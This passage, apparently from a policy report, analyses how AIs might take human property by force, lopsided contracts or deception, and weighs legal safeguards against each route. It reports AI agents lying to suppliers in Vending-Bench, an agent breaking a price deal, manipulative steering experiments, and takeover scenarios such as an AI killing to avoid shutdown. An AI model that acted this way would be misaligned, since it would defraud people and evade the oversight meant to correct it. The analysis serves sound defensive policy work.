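Force is also hard to hide. Owners have to know about it, because it works by making them comply against their will, and their neighbours learn they may be next. Salib and Goldstein expect that if an AI killed one chief executive to avoid being shut down, a much broader group would retaliate. An AI that attacked at all would therefore have reason to disable everyone who might respond.

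### Output under War Communism

Soviet Russia's economy did badly under mass seizure even though the seizers won. Between 1918 and 1921, under War Communism, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and eliminated private trade. Assadi recounts that Lenin expected socialism to make Russia the greatest state in the world within half a year. Instead, industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, according to the figures Assadi gave Filan. Urban wages fell by about two thirds, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people. Within a few years, Lenin gave up trying to abolish property.

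Seizure can reduce a harvest even when nobody destroys any crops. If soldiers will take all the grain a family doesn't eat, the family has no reason to plant more than it needs. Because the damage comes from people expecting seizure, it can also affect owners who have lost nothing yet.

The figures don't measure how much the seizures alone destroyed. Russia had just left a world war and was fighting a civil war, and both would have cut output under any policy. Idle factories can also restart, so an 80 percent fall in output doesn't mean that industry lost 80 percent of its value. The Bolsheviks also threatened nearly every owner at once, and a taker that singled out one group might frighten everyone else much less.

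### A model with invented numbers

The first section's formula for expected profit, V − C − pL, left out destruction. Adding it gives

net gain = V(1 − d) − c − pL

The taking destroys a share d of the asset's value V, and c is what the taker spends, including any payment to the owner. As before, the taker loses L with probability p. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how these quantities combine.

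| Route | V | d | c | p | L | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 100 | 0.4 | 20 | 1 | 30 | 10 |
| Lopsided contract | 100 | 0 | 62 | 0.1 | 60 | 32 |
| Deceptive deal | 100 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.4 | 110 | 41 |

Most of the 62 in the second row is the price paid to the owner. If the taker pays the owner 58 and spends 4 on lawyers and computing, the owner gets about the same fraction of market value as the seller of the painting in the first section. Courts rarely undo a contract only because the price was low, so p is small. The deceiver pays the owner almost nothing but runs a bigger risk, because a court could order it to return the property and pay a penalty.

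The owner would rank the routes differently, because she loses 42 under the contract but nearly everything to force or an undetected fraud. Both sides therefore do better under the contract than under force, which is partly why the contract is hard to argue against.

Small changes can alter the ranking. If the chance of exposing the deceptive deal rose from 40 to 49 percent, the contract would become a better choice than deception. Force would be better than the contract if it destroyed less than 18 percent of the asset instead of 40 percent, and better than deception if it destroyed less than 9 percent.

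Legal contracts also have an advantage over deception when the same scheme is used on many owners. Suppose a deceiver cheats 100 owners, with a 1 percent chance of exposure each time, and a single exposure leads all 100 to compare notes and sue. The chance of exposure is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, and the average gain per owner falls to about 15. Exposure does much less harm to someone who has made 100 legal but lopsided contracts, because owners who learn that they sold too cheaply still have no claim. Someone who wants most of an economy therefore has more reason to stay within the law than someone who wants a single asset.

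### A taker nobody can punish

If nobody can punish the taker, L is zero, and deception yields 85, force 40 and the contract 38. Force now yields more than the contract because paying the owner 58 costs more than fighting.

For force to beat deception as well, its cost and the value it destroys would have to total less than 15. Salib and Goldstein describe an AI that might manage this because it could make extremely deadly weapons at trivial cost, leave the world's resources untouched, and act before people could destroy what they were about to lose. They think an AI would have to be very powerful to do all this.

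Owners can make force less attractive by threatening to destroy what an attacker wants, much as retreating armies burn their own crops. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs ever took over, since losing those chips would probably hurt AIs more than people. But this works only if people notice the taking, so it would not prevent one carried out through a sale that looks fair.

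Weak agents can be hard to punish too. Salib and Goldstein think legal penalties alone would not deter an AI that owns nothing and already expects its developer to delete it, because such an AI has little to fear from a fine.

Lawful taking can also make force safer for the taker over time. Someone who buys property cheaply while courts still work might eventually have enough money to influence the legislature that funds those courts. The remaining owners would then face a more powerful taker than the one they first bargained with.

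### Whether other owners would object

The model treats each taking as involving only the taker and the owner. Assadi thinks this leaves out the main protection for property, which is how everyone else would react. Private and state property in Alaska, for example, is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it and would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next, and would work and invest less. AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave human property alone, even if human labour had become worthless and people lived entirely off what they owned.

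Filan doubted that this would protect people who produce nothing. Robbing Alaskans might discourage other workers, but AIs could decide to take only from those who do no useful work, and productive AIs would then have nothing to fear. Assadi answered that most AIs will eventually become obsolete as newer models do their jobs better. An AI that had helped establish a rule allowing this would then be subject to it and could lose its own savings.

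He added that even an AI that never expected to become obsolete might worry about how weaker AIs would react. If they thought they were next, they might strike or demand higher wages. Suppose they earn 40 a year and would want a tenth more to work under that threat. Robbing humans would then cost the strongest AIs 4 a year, so it would be worth it only if human property yielded more than that. On this reasoning, people would be safer once they owned only a small part of the economy.

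Assadi accepts that AIs might settle on another rule, such as property rights only for AIs, or only for those that are much better than humans at coordinating. He doesn't expect the second, because unequal parties routinely share a legal system. Amazon uses corporate structures that a beach ice cream seller may never understand, but it doesn't take his property. A single AI far ahead of all others would not have to worry about anyone's reaction. Assadi gives a 5 to 10 percent chance to the rapid self-improvement that might produce such an AI.

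### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein rely on trade instead of fear. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which humans and an AI can each attack or ignore the other. If both ignore each other, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

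A treaty not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, sue and make ordinary contracts, such as trading a vaccine design for computing time. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000. But the two sides can keep trading, and after 1,667 trades each has gained more than it would have from a successful attack.

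They leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. But with enough discounting, no number of rounds would suffice. If each round is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With daily trades, this means valuing next year's gains at about 80 percent or more of this year's, which seems a mild requirement, but with one trade a year it would take extraordinary patience.

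Peace also requires trust, because an AI that expects an attack does better by attacking too, even when trade is worth more in the long run. If future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only when the chance of an attack is below one half. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this problem and suggest granting the rights while AIs are still weak, to show that humans mean to cooperate.

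Their model has only two players, a simplification that *From Conflict to Coexistence* criticises. In Filan's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib says the argument doesn't cover AIs so strong that they have little to fear from a war. The argument also depends on people having something to sell, but unlike Assadi's, it doesn't depend on many AIs watching one another.

If people have only their property to sell, trade protects them until the AIs have bought it all. After that, the protection depends on whether human labour is worth hiring. Salib and Goldstein think it might be, even if AIs are better at every job. An AI that is short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need advanced chips to live and the AI could use its own for something more valuable. But if the AI is short of energy, which people also use, it would gain more by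 taking their power supply and letting them starve.

### Shared law and its critics

The economist Robin Hanson made an earlier case for relying on law in a 2009 blog post, quoted in Foresight's *Prefer Law To Values*. He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. He thought people could have a long and prosperous future if the robots used the same law among themselves as with humans. This is less demanding for developers than giving every AI human values.

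Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, similarly compares humans in a world of AIs to today's retirees. He says Americans with six-figure salaries give up about a fifth of their income to support old people, mostly strangers, because paying is easier than becoming an outlaw or emigrating, though they might leave if the rate were 99 percent. He thinks AIs would likewise accept human laws that weren't too burdensome. A reader objects in a comment under his post that groups have rarely, if ever, kept political power after losing their economic power. Retirees can vote, and most of them once worked alongside the people who now pay for them.

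Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The book's *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* responds to arguments like these by saying that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours. A farmer's neighbours don't consider him a thief or start locking their doors because he takes eggs from his hens. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds, or jointly build a new AI that they all trust. People couldn't safely join such arrangements because they couldn't tell an honest design from one meant to cheat them.

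Assadi doubts that coordination would be so easy, because neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside, and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. He also told Filan that animals are a poor comparison because hens, unlike people, can't understand an offer or keep a bargain. Filan replied that many animals seem to understand not wanting to die, and people kill them anyway.

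Weaker AIs that watched stronger ones rob people might conclude that only humans had lost their rights, or that anyone who stops being useful loses their rights, which would threaten the weaker AIs too. Nobody can know in advance which conclusion they would draw, but people are easy to tell apart from AIs, which makes the first conclusion easier to reach than Assadi allows.

### When the taking is lawful

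Even if Assadi is right about force, his argument does little to rule out lopsided contracts. An AI landlord that hears of a widow who sold her house for 58 percent of its value would see that she bargained badly, and would have no reason to doubt its own title. It might even want the courts to uphold the sale, because it depends on them to enforce contracts as written. In that case its interest in secure property, which is supposed to protect the widow, would help the buyer keep her house.

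Hanson's retiree has a similar problem. She can move to a country with honest judges and no burglars and still sign an annuity contract in a language she reads badly. Locals who live under the same law can read their contracts, even though they may bargain just as hard with one another.

Changes in the law are more likely to worry other owners, because a statute is public and the next one could target them. But the historical cases suggest that the alarm can stay within the targeted group. Other American landowners don't seem to have feared for their own titles during allotment, and England's large landowners had no reason to see enclosure as a threat, because they had requested it.

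Fraud falls somewhere in between. Once people hear about it, it can make them distrust the whole market, as when suppliers stop believing any buyer's quotes. AIs that trade honestly would lose money from this distrust and might want to punish the liar, but they would first have to find out about the fraud.

Salib and Goldstein's game rewards continued trade but does little to determine how the gains are divided. In their example, each side has 1 without a deal and 3 with one. A person would still gain from a deal that gave her 1.1 and the AI 4.9, but she would then need about 4,550 rounds, instead of 1,667, before peace had given her more than a successful attack. That makes an attack more tempting, which could restrain a greedy AI as long as people were strong enough to attack and knew how little they were getting. If either condition failed, the AI could keep nearly all the gains from trade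 and still have peace.

Property rights for AIs might make violent seizure less likely but lawful seizure easier. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI with property has something to lose, so the law could punish it for fraud as well as violence. In the invented numbers, this moves an AI from the case where L is zero back to the original table, where force drops from second place to last, but deception still ranks first and the lopsided contract second. The AI could also legally own whatever it gained, without needing a human to hold the title.

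### Whether weaker AI agents would want protection

Stronger AI agents could also cheat weaker ones, which gives the weaker ones a reason to want rules against it. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, lost a lot of money to fraudulent wholesalers in Vending-Bench. A law against false price quotes protects anyone who might receive one, so people could benefit from a rule that AIs wanted for themselves.

A weaker AI agent may cheat people while stronger agents cheat it. Suppose it loses 5 a year to stronger agents and gains 8 a year from humans. A general ban on cheating would leave it 3 a year worse off, while a ban that protected only AIs would leave it 5 better off, so it would support the narrower ban and oppose the general one. The agents most likely to support protection for everyone are those that lose more to stronger AIs than they gain from people.

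Whether the rules protect humans also depends on their form. AIs might protect themselves by checking each other's code, or by requiring every offer to come with a proof that only software can read. These methods could work well between machines but do nothing for a person buying a house without an agent.

Weaker agents also have to notice their losses before they can object. In Project Deal, people with the weaker model gave no sign of knowing they had done worse, and there is no reason to think their agents knew either. Agents that do notice may want a rule only when it helps them. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, broke a price agreement and then reported the rival that matched its price.

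For now, when an agent is cheated, its principal bears the loss. A small shop whose purchasing agent keeps overpaying has the same interest in honest quotes as a household does. Unlike the agent, the shop can lobby and sue, and its owner can vote. Such firms could be useful allies for consumers, at least until they get better agents and start profiting from the same tricks.

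## Legal safeguards and what they add to the price

Consumers and honest firms that want protection from cheating agents could build on the law's many existing rules against bad bargains. In the model from the previous section, a taker's net gain is V(1 − d) − c − pL. A safeguard can raise the taker's costs (c), the chance that someone catches it (p), or its loss if they do (L). Many of the oldest rules mainly raise L, which has little effect when p is close to zero.

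### Rules that undo bargains

American courts generally let people cancel a contract for misrepresentation if the other side's false statement was fraudulent or important, led them to agree, and was reasonable to believe. English courts apply a similar test. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a solicitor looking for a partner told a buyer that his practice earned about £300 a year. He produced papers that would have shown it earned much less, but the buyer did not study them. The Court of Appeal let the buyer out of the deal anyway, because someone who makes a false statement can't object that the other side should have checked it.

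Claude Opus 5.5 made this kind of false statement in Vending-Bench when it told a supplier that it was paying $1.00 for a soda that cost it $1.35. Silence is much safer for a taker. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a New Orleans merchant learned that the War of 1812 had ended and bought tobacco from a seller who hadn't heard the news. The price soon rose by 30 to 50 percent. The US Supreme Court said the buyer had no duty to share what he knew. Courts have since made exceptions, such as for hidden defects in houses, but an AI agent that knows your land is worth more than you think can usually buy it without telling you.

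Undue influence means unfair pressure on someone who is vulnerable or who trusts the other party. *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966) concerned a Californian teacher who had just been arrested. He had gone 40 hours without sleep when two school officials came to his apartment and told him to resign at once or face a public dismissal. He signed, then tried to withdraw his resignation after the criminal charges were dropped. The appeals court allowed his claim to proceed. It listed warning signs such as an odd time or place, a demand to decide immediately, several persuaders against one person, and no chance to consult an adviser. A late-night chat with an AI companion could easily have some of these features, though the court looked for several together.

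The doctrine of unconscionability comes closest to covering lopsided contracts. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965), a woman on a small government income had bought about $1,800 of household goods on credit over five years and paid $1,400. The store's contract spread each payment across all her purchases, so she never finished paying for any single item. When she fell behind after buying a stereo, the store tried to take everything back. The appeals court said judges could refuse to enforce such a contract if one side lacked a meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favoured the other.

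Few bad deals meet that test. The person whose Haiku agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $38 in Project Deal would almost certainly lose in court, because $38 is not an outrageous price for one.

Cooling-off periods let buyers cancel a purchase without proving wrongdoing. American buyers have three business days to cancel many sales made at their homes, and EU consumers have 14 days to return most things they buy online. These periods work well against sales pressure that wears off quickly. They do less when the loss appears later, as when a retired couple's structured note fails in its fourth year. An AI assistant that talked someone into a purchase could also keep reassuring them until the 14 days had passed.

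### Why the victim has to notice

Victims can sue over a false quote only if they discover it. In the model, the deceptive deal brings in 85 before punishment, so deterring it requires a loss L greater than 85/p, where p is the probability that the victim discovers the lie. L must exceed 212.5 if victims discover the lie 40 percent of the time, and 1,700, or seventeen times the value of the property, if they discover it 5 percent of the time.

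Legislatures sometimes raise penalties for this reason. American antitrust law, for example, lets victims of a cartel claim three times their losses. But no court can collect 1,700 from a firm that owns 500, and a penalty that large would ruin an honest firm if a court made a mistake. At low detection rates, raising p usually makes more sense.

Better detection does little about a lopsided contract, though. If the deal was lawful, it would only tell the seller how much she lost.

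### Property, liability and inalienability

In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished three ways the law can protect what people have. Under a property rule, anyone who wants your house has to get your agreement and pay the price you accept. Under a liability rule, they can take it without your agreement if they pay an amount that someone else sets, as when a government takes land for a road. Under an inalienability rule, you can't transfer it even if you want to.

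A property rule protects people well against a neighbour who wants their garden, because they can refuse to sell, but less well against someone who is very good at persuading them. If an AI agent can talk a widow into selling for 58, requiring her consent has added little to the agent's costs.

Liability rules depend on the valuer's judgement instead of the owner's. English commissioners valued common rights under something like a liability rule, and villagers who couldn't prove their rights got nothing. If a court relied on a valuation tool that the buyer could influence, owners might get less than they would have accepted voluntarily.

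Inalienability is the only safeguard that still works after the owner has agreed to a bad sale. A contract to sell inalienable property is void, so the buyer gains nothing by persuading the owner to sign. The trust that protected allotted Native American land worked this way, and the evidence suggests that it kept land in its owners' hands. The trust also left owners unable to borrow against their land.

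Limits on borrowing against a home can cost borrowers a lot. Suppose a homeowner needs $50,000 to start a business, and a bank would charge 6 percent if it could take the house after a default and 15 percent if it couldn't. A rule against mortgages would cost her $4,500 a year in extra interest. If no bank would lend without the house as security, she couldn't start the business. People also lose freedom, which can't be measured in money. Someone who wants to sell her home and move near her grandchildren may reasonably resent a law that treats her as unable to look after her own interests.

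### Homes, pensions and large transfers

Many legal systems protect only a few essential assets. Florida stops most creditors from forcing the sale of a family's home, however much it is worth. This would help an owner who owed money under a ruinous contract, but she could still sell or mortgage the house.

American law protects private pensions more strictly, because workers generally can't sign away benefits before they receive them. This rule would stop an AI agent from buying a nurse's pension at a tenth of its value, but it can also keep victims of theft from being repaid. In *Guidry v. Sheet Metal Workers National Pension Fund* (1990), a union official had embezzled more than $377,000 from his union, and the Supreme Court refused to let the union recover the money from his pension.

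A rule requiring approval leaves people more freedom. They can sell, but somebody else has to check the deal first. If a reviewer insisted that the owner in the model get at least 90, the taker would spend 94 including its other costs, and its gain from the lopsided contract would fall from 32 to zero. (It would be 6 if approval also protected the deal from later challenges.)

Approval can also become a formality. In 2015 the Washington Post described a Baltimore woman who was due monthly payments as compensation for childhood lead poisoning. She sold payments then worth about $338,000 for less than $63,000, although Maryland required a judge to approve such sales. When a judge hears only from the company and a seller who needs cash, nobody argues that the price is too low. Approval would work better if the reviewer had to get a competing offer before approving a sale.

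Regulators can restrict which financial products sellers offer. In 2011, Belgium's financial regulator asked banks to stop selling households structured products whose formulas combined more than three mechanisms, and most of the industry agreed. Regulators could also require banks to use Zuckerman's tamper-resistant layout for pooled securities. Such rules are easy to check, because an inspector can count the mechanisms in a formula without working out what the product is worth. But they also block some good products and give sellers a reason to find ways to overcharge with two mechanisms.

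### Europe's ban on manipulation

The European Union has gone further than most governments in banning manipulation by AI. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists four conditions a case has to meet: someone supplies or uses an AI system; the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques; the techniques aim to distort people's behaviour or have that effect; and they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

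This year's amendments to the Act left the ban in place. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that they took effect in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and prohibited AI systems that generate certain sexual images. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. As of April, AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* had found no reported action under any of the bans, but national authorities could not yet impose fines.

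The manipulation ban covers some of the conduct in this report. An assistant that lied to a widow to get her savings would probably meet all four of the ban's conditions. A related ban prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities, and Simont Braun's *Boundaries Of AI* (2026) gives the example of a system that targets older people with personalised scams.

The ban may not cover milder steering. It applies only to techniques that change someone's decision by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", as quoted in RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices*. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the model that was told not to deceive people was nearly as good at steering their investments as the model that was told to manipulate them. If the first model used true but one-sided arguments, it may not have broken any rule. *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that common and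 legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

Lawyers also have to work out how much intent matters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban can apply even when nobody meant to manipulate anyone, so it could cover an AI agent that finds a misleading sales pitch without being asked for one. But the law firm Freshfields points out that the Commission may not count incidental manipulation. A seller whose agent had learned to exploit lonely customers would presumably argue that the exploitation was a side effect of training it to sell.

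The requirement of significant harm is a bigger obstacle. Someone who overpays by $140 for a fitness tracker has hardly suffered significant harm. But the text mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could argue that a million small losses add up to significant harm. Critics have called the ban inadequate for several years, and *Regulating AI* (Zhong et al., 2024) proposed specific changes to strengthen it. The argument for keeping a high threshold is that almost all advertising tries to influence people, so a law against every unfair nudge would give regulators power over most of what shops say.

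A company that breaks one of the AI Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026) explains for the newest bans in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion manipulates a million customers and makes €400 from each of them every year. The maximum fine is €700 million. After two years the company has gained €800 million, so it would profit even if it were certain to pay the full fine, unless it also had to repay its customers.

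The Act can also raise a taker's costs before anyone complains. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, companies that sell general-purpose chatbots should build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable manipulation. A shop that wanted a manipulative sales agent would then have to get around those safeguards or train its own model.

Since August, chatbots in the EU have also had to identify themselves as AI. This rule would help victims of romance scams if criminals followed it, but they are unlikely to. It would probably help ordinary shoppers less, because people in the steering experiments followed the AI's advice even though they knew it was an AI.

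### Loyalty to the user

An AI shopping assistant could have a legal duty to act in its user's interest, much as a lawyer or trustee does. Desai and Riedl find that current work on AI agents largely lacks the duty of loyalty and the conflict-of-interest rules that bind human agents. They want developers to train agents to be loyal and limit what they can do through the interfaces that connect them to shops, banks and other services.

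A duty of loyalty would make the hidden goals in the shopping experiment unlawful, even if the assistant never used a manipulative technique and nobody suffered significant harm. A regulator would also find a breach easier to prove, because it would only need to find the instruction to promote a particular product, not decide whether a friendly remark was manipulative.

The main objection is that someone has to pay for the assistant. Many people will want a free one, and commissions from sellers are an obvious way to fund it. Britain had a similar problem with human financial advisers, and banned most commissions on new investment advice from the end of 2012. The ban removed an incentive to recommend expensive funds, but many people with small savings then found advice too expensive. A poorer household might be better off with a free assistant that discloses its commissions than with no assistant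 at all.

A loyal agent also protects only its own user. The Vending-Bench agents lied to suppliers partly because they served their principal so single-mindedly. If every agent became perfectly loyal, companies' agents would bargain even harder against customers, and a customer with a weak agent would still lose the negotiation.

### Registering AI agents

To sue over a bad deal, the victim needs to know who was behind it. An AI agent may copy itself, hire other agents and shut down before the victim finds out. To solve this, *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company called the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp". People would own it and AI agents would run it. It could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued.

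Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, and anything an agent signed with it would legally count as the company's act. The agent in charge could give others narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100. A bank or shop could check the permission against a public registry in a fraction of a second, and investigators could trace any deal back to the company's human owners.

Arbel and colleagues expect some firms to adopt the registration system voluntarily because customers would trust a registered agent more. But pedestrians can't choose whether to deal with an AI car that hits them, and money launderers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues therefore think the law should eventually require agents to register before taking significant actions, and businesses to check that they have.

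The A-corp is also supposed to influence the AI itself. An agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so it has a reason to avoid fines that would use them up and to keep the company's key away from agents that might misuse it. An A-corp whose agents fought over its money would soon run out, so the surviving A-corps should be those whose agents work towards compatible goals and respond to legal penalties.

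In the model, registration raises p by making takers easier to find, and it makes L greater than zero for an AI that previously owned nothing. Registration doesn't help victims notice that something is wrong. For example, a supplier could look up the owner of the agent that invented a $1.00 quote, but would first need a reason to doubt the quote.

Limited liability would also weaken deterrence. Arbel and colleagues want A-corp owners normally to risk only what they have put into the company. Suppose an A-corp makes the deceptive deal from the model, passes the proceeds to its owner, and keeps 30 in its account. Even if the chance of exposure is 80 percent, the expected penalty is only 24, so the deal still earns 61. To deter it, the company would have to hold more than 106 that a court could seize. The proposal partly addresses this by letting courts make owners pay if they underfunded the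 company or used it for fraud. Arbel and colleagues would also consider unlimited liability if experience shows a need for it. A required deposit or insurance policy might be simpler, though it would keep out some small honest firms.

If the owner can empty the company's account at any time, the AI may also have little to protect. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners could let a well-behaved AI spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary, but many owners might hesitate to do this.

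A bigger objection is that successful A-corps could gradually gain control of most of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that the gains from AI would otherwise probably go to a few technology companies, and that voters could tax A-corps or exclude them from critical industries. This is a fair answer as long as voters control the legislature. It is weaker against the danger in this report, because A-corps that owned most of the economy could spend some of their wealth persuading legislators to lower their taxes.

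### Denying or granting legal personality

States that have denied AI legal personality take nearly the opposite approach. Its advantage is simplicity, since a person or company stays responsible for whatever the AI does. This works well for an ordinary firm's AI sales agent, because the firm has assets and can change the agent's instructions.

Liability works less well as agents become more independent. Hadfield and Koh point out that the law seldom holds people liable for things they could neither foresee nor prevent. Someone who tells an agent to make $1 million may have no idea that it will cheat a pensioner in another country. Courts could hold users strictly liable anyway, but then careful people might stop using agents for useful work, while careless people with no savings would have little to lose.

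Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue. They don't think rights such as protection from arbitrary shutdown would be enough, because people could not credibly promise to respect them and every concession to one side would be a loss to the other.

The right to sue would let AIs enforce harmful contracts against people, a drawback that gets little attention in the theory. An AI that had talked a family into a terrible but lawful contract could take them to court, perhaps with better legal arguments than their lawyer's. Today it would need a human to sue, and that human might refuse. A government that granted AIs contract rights could reduce the danger, while still leaving AIs with something to lose, by requiring independent review before courts enforce an AI's contract against people for more than a set amount.

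Licensing is a less drastic option. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents might need special training and testing before they work in fields such as law or finance, as human professionals do. They also discuss permanent records of agents' behavior, which would let customers avoid known cheats. But an agent might falsify its record, and a permanent blacklist could punish it for an honest mistake long after its developer had fixed the problem.

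### Agents that follow the law

Developers could try to build an agent that won't lie, rather than catch one that does. Kolt calls the general approach legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to comply with legal rules and respect the values behind them. If it worked, it would remove the deceptive deal from the agent's options, even where p was zero.

Training AI agents to refuse to commit fraud is attractive because it would prevent fraud that their users don't know about. Kolt describes a start-up founder who has AI agents research the market, build a prototype and write a pitch to investors, all without supervision. If the pitch contains inflated forecasts, investors might lose money to a fraud that the founder didn't know about. Vending-Bench is also somewhat encouraging, since GPT-6 Astra finished with the most money of the models compared there and did not lie to suppliers.

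But legislators wrote today's laws for people, and they often left loopholes because few people had the time or skill to find them. An agent that obeyed every word of the tax code might still be able to search it for gaps all day. An agent could also use a lopsided contract to buy the widow's house for 58 without breaking any law.

Developers could instead train agents to meet a higher standard than the law requires, for instance to refuse to exploit a customer's obvious mistake. Firms might not want to buy such an agent if their competitors used one that bargained harder, so a rule for all developers would help. Even then, people can remove the safeguards from models that are free to download, and Arbel and colleagues note that this has already happened.

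### Influence over lawmaking

Changing the law is the hardest route to expropriation to make more expensive, because people in a democracy have the right to ask for new laws. Constitutions can limit the damage. For example, the US government must pay compensation when it takes private land for public use, which raises c. But it doesn't have to compensate owners for most new taxes or regulations, even if they lose a lot.

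Lobbying disclosure raises p by showing who is behind a proposal. The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires paid lobbyists to register and report their clients and spending, but it mainly covers direct contact with officials and leaves out campaigns that encourage the public to write in. A company could therefore pay for a campaign of 20,000 AI-assisted letters to Congress without having to disclose it under the Act.

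Legislators could close this gap by requiring large letter-writing campaigns to name their funders and confirm that each sender agreed to the letter. The timing of these checks matters because fraud may otherwise come to light only after a decision. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission in its 2017 dispute over internet rules were fake, but published the finding more than three years after the vote.

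The main objection to identity checks is free speech. The Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in 1995, partly because people with unpopular opinions may fear retaliation. Identity checks would also discourage some genuine letters, especially from people who distrust the government. A rule that applied only to paid campaigns above a certain size would avoid most of these problems, though an AI agent could get around it by splitting one campaign into a hundred small ones.

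Disclosure is also useful only if people can act on what they learn. Everyone in an English village could find out who wanted enclosure, but knowing this did little to help the smallholders.

### Rerunning the deceptive deal

In the model, the deceptive deal earns the taker 41 when the chance of exposure is 40 percent. If better detection raises that chance to 80 percent, the expected penalty doubles from 44 to 88 and the taker loses 3. The deal becomes unprofitable once the chance of exposure passes 77 percent.

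Better records could help raise p that far. A law could require firms to keep their agents' messages and reasoning, and let an independent auditor compare them with the firms' invoices. Andon Labs caught the false soda quote this way. The auditor wouldn't have to wait for a victim to notice a lie and complain.

Auditors who knew the going rate for each deal could also check hundreds of a seller's deals in an afternoon and spot lopsided pricing that no single customer could. Courts or lawmakers would still have to decide whether the overcharge was wrong.

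Trying to detect more deception also produces more false accusations. Suppose 5 of every 100 deals are deceptive, and an automated check catches 80 percent of them but flags 5 percent of honest deals. It would correctly flag 4 deals and wrongly flag 4.75, so more than half of its accusations would be false. Firms would need a fair hearing before paying a penalty, and hearings take time and money. Keeping every message also creates a large store of customers' private information that a thief or another AI agent might try to obtain.

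### When force becomes the better choice

In the model, a taker that can no longer profit from deception would turn to the lopsided contract, which still yields 32. This is better for the owner than deception. But if the law then made lopsided contracts much easier to undo, the taker might do better by using force.

The numbers below use the same invented model. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

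| Legal change | Force | Lopsided contract | Deceptive deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 32 | 41 |
| Chance of exposing deception rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | 10 | 32 | −3 |
| Chance of undoing a lopsided contract rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | 10 | 8 | −3 |
| Loss from using force rises from 30 to 45 | −5 | 8 | −3 |

In the third row, force becomes the best option even though its cost has not fallen. This happens once the chance of undoing the contract passes about 47 percent. Force would also become the best option if a reviewer made the buyer pay 90 for the house. A government that wants fairer bargains therefore also has to keep the cost of force high. With AI, this means guarding weapons, laboratories and power stations, and being able to switch agents off. Engineers and security services would do most of this work.

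An ordinary company today is unlikely to turn to force when a legal safeguard blocks its plans. A bank that can't sell overpriced notes won't take its customers' money by force, because its directors would go to prison. It is more likely to move to a country with weaker rules or ask the legislature to repeal the ban, so a safeguard on one lawful route may only push it towards another. The risk that safeguards lead to force matters mainly for an AI that is strong enough to fight and has little fear of the courts.

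If nobody can punish the taker, better detection achieves nothing. A rule that made the taker pay 90 would cut the contract's gain from 38 to 6, but the gains from deception and force would not change. Legal safeguards are useful before an AI becomes impossible to punish, partly because they can slow its accumulation of wealth.

Honest trade can reduce an AI's temptation to expropriate people without making every method more expensive. Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI with a steady lawful income has less reason to go rogue. An AI that could earn 12 by honest trade, and would lose that income by attacking anyone, should prefer trade to force worth 10. Regulators who block unfair deals should therefore try to keep fair ones easy to make. Like trade-based arguments generally, this one fails if people run out of things the AI wants to buy.

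### Who would enforce the rules

European enforcement is starting small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit that evaluates advanced models has 36 staff. National authorities handle most other AI systems, which would normally include a shop's manipulative sales agent. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts will help, and that the EU has set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could be especially useful where customers can't see what happened, because a firm's employees may be able to read its agents' instructions.

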